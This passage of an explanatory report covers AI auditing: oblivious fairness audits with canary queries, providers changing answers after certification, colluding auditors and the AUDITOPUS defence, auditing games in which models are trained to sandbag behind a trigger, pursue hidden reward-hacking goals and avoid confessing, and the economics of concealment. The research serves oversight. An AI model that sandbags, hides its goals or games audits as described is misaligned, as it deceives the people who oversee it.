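2. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic fingerprint.
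3. The auditor secretly picks a random subset, retrieves only those answers, and measures the gap.

The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of the same size. Retrieving an answer from a one-gigabyte database takes about a tenth of a second. The main burden is answering the extra candidate queries, which both honest and dishonest providers must do.

Godinot and colleagues calculated how often 50 canaries would catch a provider that wanted to hide half its gap. They set q at 0.8 and made the candidate set twice as large as the audit.

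| Data and groups compared | True gap, points | Smaller group's share | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, by race | 16.4 | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| Criminal defendants, by gender | 14.8 | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card holders, by gender | 2.8 | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 0.8 | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement depends on how cautious the provider is. The theorem behind these figures gives a number of alterations sufficient to pass with high probability, but a provider might pass with fewer. In every setting tested, the theorem's number was so high that the simulated provider removed its whole gap instead of half. This is why detection roughly doubles when it starts low.

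In the first row, a provider that wanted an 80% chance of passing would only need to reduce the gap to about 6.5 points, by a standard estimate of sampling error. Detection would then be around 75%, compared with 68% in an ordinary audit. An oblivious audit stops a provider from tailoring its answers to the exact queries, which Meta reportedly did, but the provider still knows the candidate set and can behave well on that set alone.

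### Why cleverly chosen queries may not help

*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) cites an earlier proof that no black-box strategy can outperform uniform random sampling if the model is sufficiently expressive. Such a model can produce almost any combination of answers, so an auditor can't use its answer to one query to predict the others. The auditor therefore can't save effort by choosing especially revealing queries.

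Verma and colleagues ask what a company could do after passing. It keeps the answers the auditor saw and changes any others. Let N be the number of people whose answers would widen the gap if changed, B the number the auditor checked, and s the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chose, the company can widen the gap by at least

(N − B)/s

Suppose there are 1,000 people in two equal groups, and the certified model approves half of each. The company could widen the gap by rejecting the 250 approved people in one group and approving the 250 rejected people in the other, so N is 500. After an audit of 100 people, the company can still create an 80-point gap. The auditor would have to check 500 people to rule out any such gap.

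This bound assumes the company can set each answer separately. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with logistic regression and small neural networks, the gap grew by less than the bound. Queries chosen by how close each case was to the model's decision boundary also did better than random ones, but a black-box auditor may be unable to see that boundary.

A certificate is therefore weak evidence about a model that the company can change the next day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends giving each finding a validity period, after which people should stop relying on it or check it again. Secret queries mixed in with ordinary traffic would also help, since a company that can't recognise them has to treat every customer as a possible auditor.

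### Auditors who pool their queries

Few auditors have enough suitable queries of their own. If ten auditors each have 15 canaries, each would detect a 2% alteration rate about 26% of the time, but together they would detect it 95% of the time. Pooling also makes the measured gap more accurate, since one hospital's patients or one employer's applicants may be unlike the wider population, but data protection law may prevent them from sharing records.

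In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), each auditor shares only four totals: the number of queries they made about each group and the number of favourable answers each group received. Adding these totals across auditors gives exactly the estimate that one auditor with all the queries would get.

A colluding auditor can make up its totals without querying the model. In one test, 20 honest auditors examined a language model that flagged toxic comments at rates 23 points apart for two religious groups. Two colluders were enough to make it look fair. Discarding unusual reports doesn't solve the problem, because honest auditors with unusual populations also send unusual reports.

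Biswas and colleagues propose a defence, AUDITOPUS, that splits the audit into rounds and compares each auditor's new report with its own earlier ones. A report S standard deviations away from the value predicted from the auditor's history gets a weight of 1/(1 + S)², so a report three standard deviations away counts for a sixteenth of its normal weight. This cut the error in the estimated gap by up to 78% on average compared with no defence. Even when 49% of auditors colluded, no very or moderately unfair model passed as fair. Verdicts on models close to the fairness limit were harder to protect, because a small shift in the estimated gap is enough to change them.

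These results are for colluders who adjust their reports every round to cancel out the honest ones. A colluder who repeated the same false proportions from the start would always match its own history and keep a weight close to 1. An honest auditor whose report happens to stray by one standard deviation gets a weight of 1/4, so the colluder would count about four times as much. AUDITOPUS also assumes that colluders don't coordinate, that the provider can't recognise the auditors' queries, and that someone vets auditors before they join, which prevents Sybil attacks.

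### Searching for a planted goal

Unlike a fairness auditor, who knows what to measure, an auditor looking for a hidden goal in a language model has to work out what the goal might be. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one team plants a goal or behaviour and others try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high reward scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective.

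A later game was much harder for the auditors. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, a model hiding what it can do. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them did worse on some tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of those distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The red team also chose the tests.

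The searchers, another three or four people, had the models' weights and could change any input, but they didn't know how the red team had trained the models. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one model in five correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and the only model they recommended deploying was a sandbagger. The red team had trained it to imitate a much smaller model, so its mistakes looked natural.

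The searchers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, which raised their score to two out of five. They still lost, partly because they ran out of time before training one of the models at all. Later analysis suggested that a few more training runs would probably have cleared that model and exposed the second sandbagger.

Removing the fault was easier than finding it. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. This training doesn't identify sandbagging models, because harmless models sometimes improved too, but a developer who only needs to know what a model can do may not need to identify them. Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging planted with a trigger may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model develops by itself.

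#### Automated searchers

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human searchers with an AI agent so the game could be repeated many times. It planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Planting one took either 6,000 example conversations or 40,000 documents describing the behaviour, all generated automatically. Further training taught the models not to confess. The searcher, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote about 25,000 tokens per investigation, then made ten guesses.

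With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activations helped with some models but did worse overall, so deeper access isn't enough if auditors can't use it well. In one case, an interpretability tool pointed to the format of programming problems, but the searcher asked general coding questions and missed that the model was faking solutions to pass tests.

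Averaged across tools, the searcher's success rate ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest, depending on how the behaviour had been planted. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and their training against confessing had penalised actual confessions as well as rewarding discreet answers. The planters already had those confessions on file, so penalising them took little extra work.

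These success rates also leave out the work of checking the guesses. A regulator who gets ten guesses still has to find out which, if any, is right. Repeating the investigation ten times would produce up to 100 guesses to check, and would help only with behaviours that the searcher sometimes finds.

### Who pays for an audit

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to require them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Compulsory audits impose a cost on developers with something to hide, who could decline a voluntary audit and save the money. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes a similar problem with voluntary standards for safety research, where a laboratory that is alone in accepting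 hostile checking falls behind its competitors.

Under a legal duty, honest and dishonest developers both pay for the audit, and concealment is a further choice. Let A be the cost of the audit, F the cost of fixing a fault and C the cost of hiding it. If the audit exposes concealment with probability π and the penalty is L, then

honest developer's cost = A + F
concealing developer's cost = A + C + π·L

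The audit's cost, A, cancels out, so spending more on the audit doesn't discourage concealment unless it raises π, the chance of exposure. Suppose fixing a fault costs $20 million, hiding it costs $1 million and the penalty is $50 million. Hiding stops being worthwhile once π reaches 38%. If hiding means altering 2% of answers, the audit needs 24 canaries that the provider can't recognise to reach 38%, and 149 to reach 95%. Deterrence can therefore take far fewer canaries than near-certain detection. But if the penalty were below $19 million, hiding the fault would cost less than fixing it even if exposure were certain.

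The calculation also assumes that the developer knows about the fault. A penalty can't deter a developer from concealing something it hasn't noticed, such as a goal that a model acquired in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "treaty-grade" for audits that people could trust even if the audited party took every opportunity to deceive. The games suggest that auditors looking for hidden goals are far from that standard.

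### Verification by lottery

Checking every claim in depth would be expensive, and independent checks are rare. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team test of its main claim. He proposes a lottery that would assign a fixed share of important safety claims to outside teams for checking. Because selection is random, a laboratory couldn't steer the teams away from its weakest claims. Authors would publish fingerprints of their files in advance, so they couldn't quietly repair the work after it was selected.

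*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) makes a similar proposal for scientific papers. It argues that checking claims chosen by lottery deters fabrication even when the chance of selection is low. As with random audits of paid work, this holds only if the penalty is large enough, and unreliable verification raises the penalty needed. If the lottery selects one claim in ten and verification succeeds only 22% of the time, as on the hardest AuditBench models, the penalty must be about 45 times what the cheat would gain. Navaie designed the lottery for research claims, not for audits of companies, and nobody has tested it.

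A lottery between companies would work poorly for frontier AI because there are few large developers, and one that wasn't picked could go unchecked for years. Instead, the auditor could check a random sample of each developer's claims in every annual audit. If a developer makes 50 safety claims and the auditor verifies five at random, the checking costs about a tenth as much as verifying them all. If five of the 50 claims were false, the auditor would have a 42% chance of picking at least one of them, but if only one were false, the chance of picking it would be 10%. The auditor should verify every claim whose failure could be catastrophic each year, rather than leave it to the draw.

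If developers must pay the outside teams when their claims come up for checking, an honest developer can face a large bill through bad luck. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams with credible plans to refute prominent claims, which would spread the cost of checking across the field.
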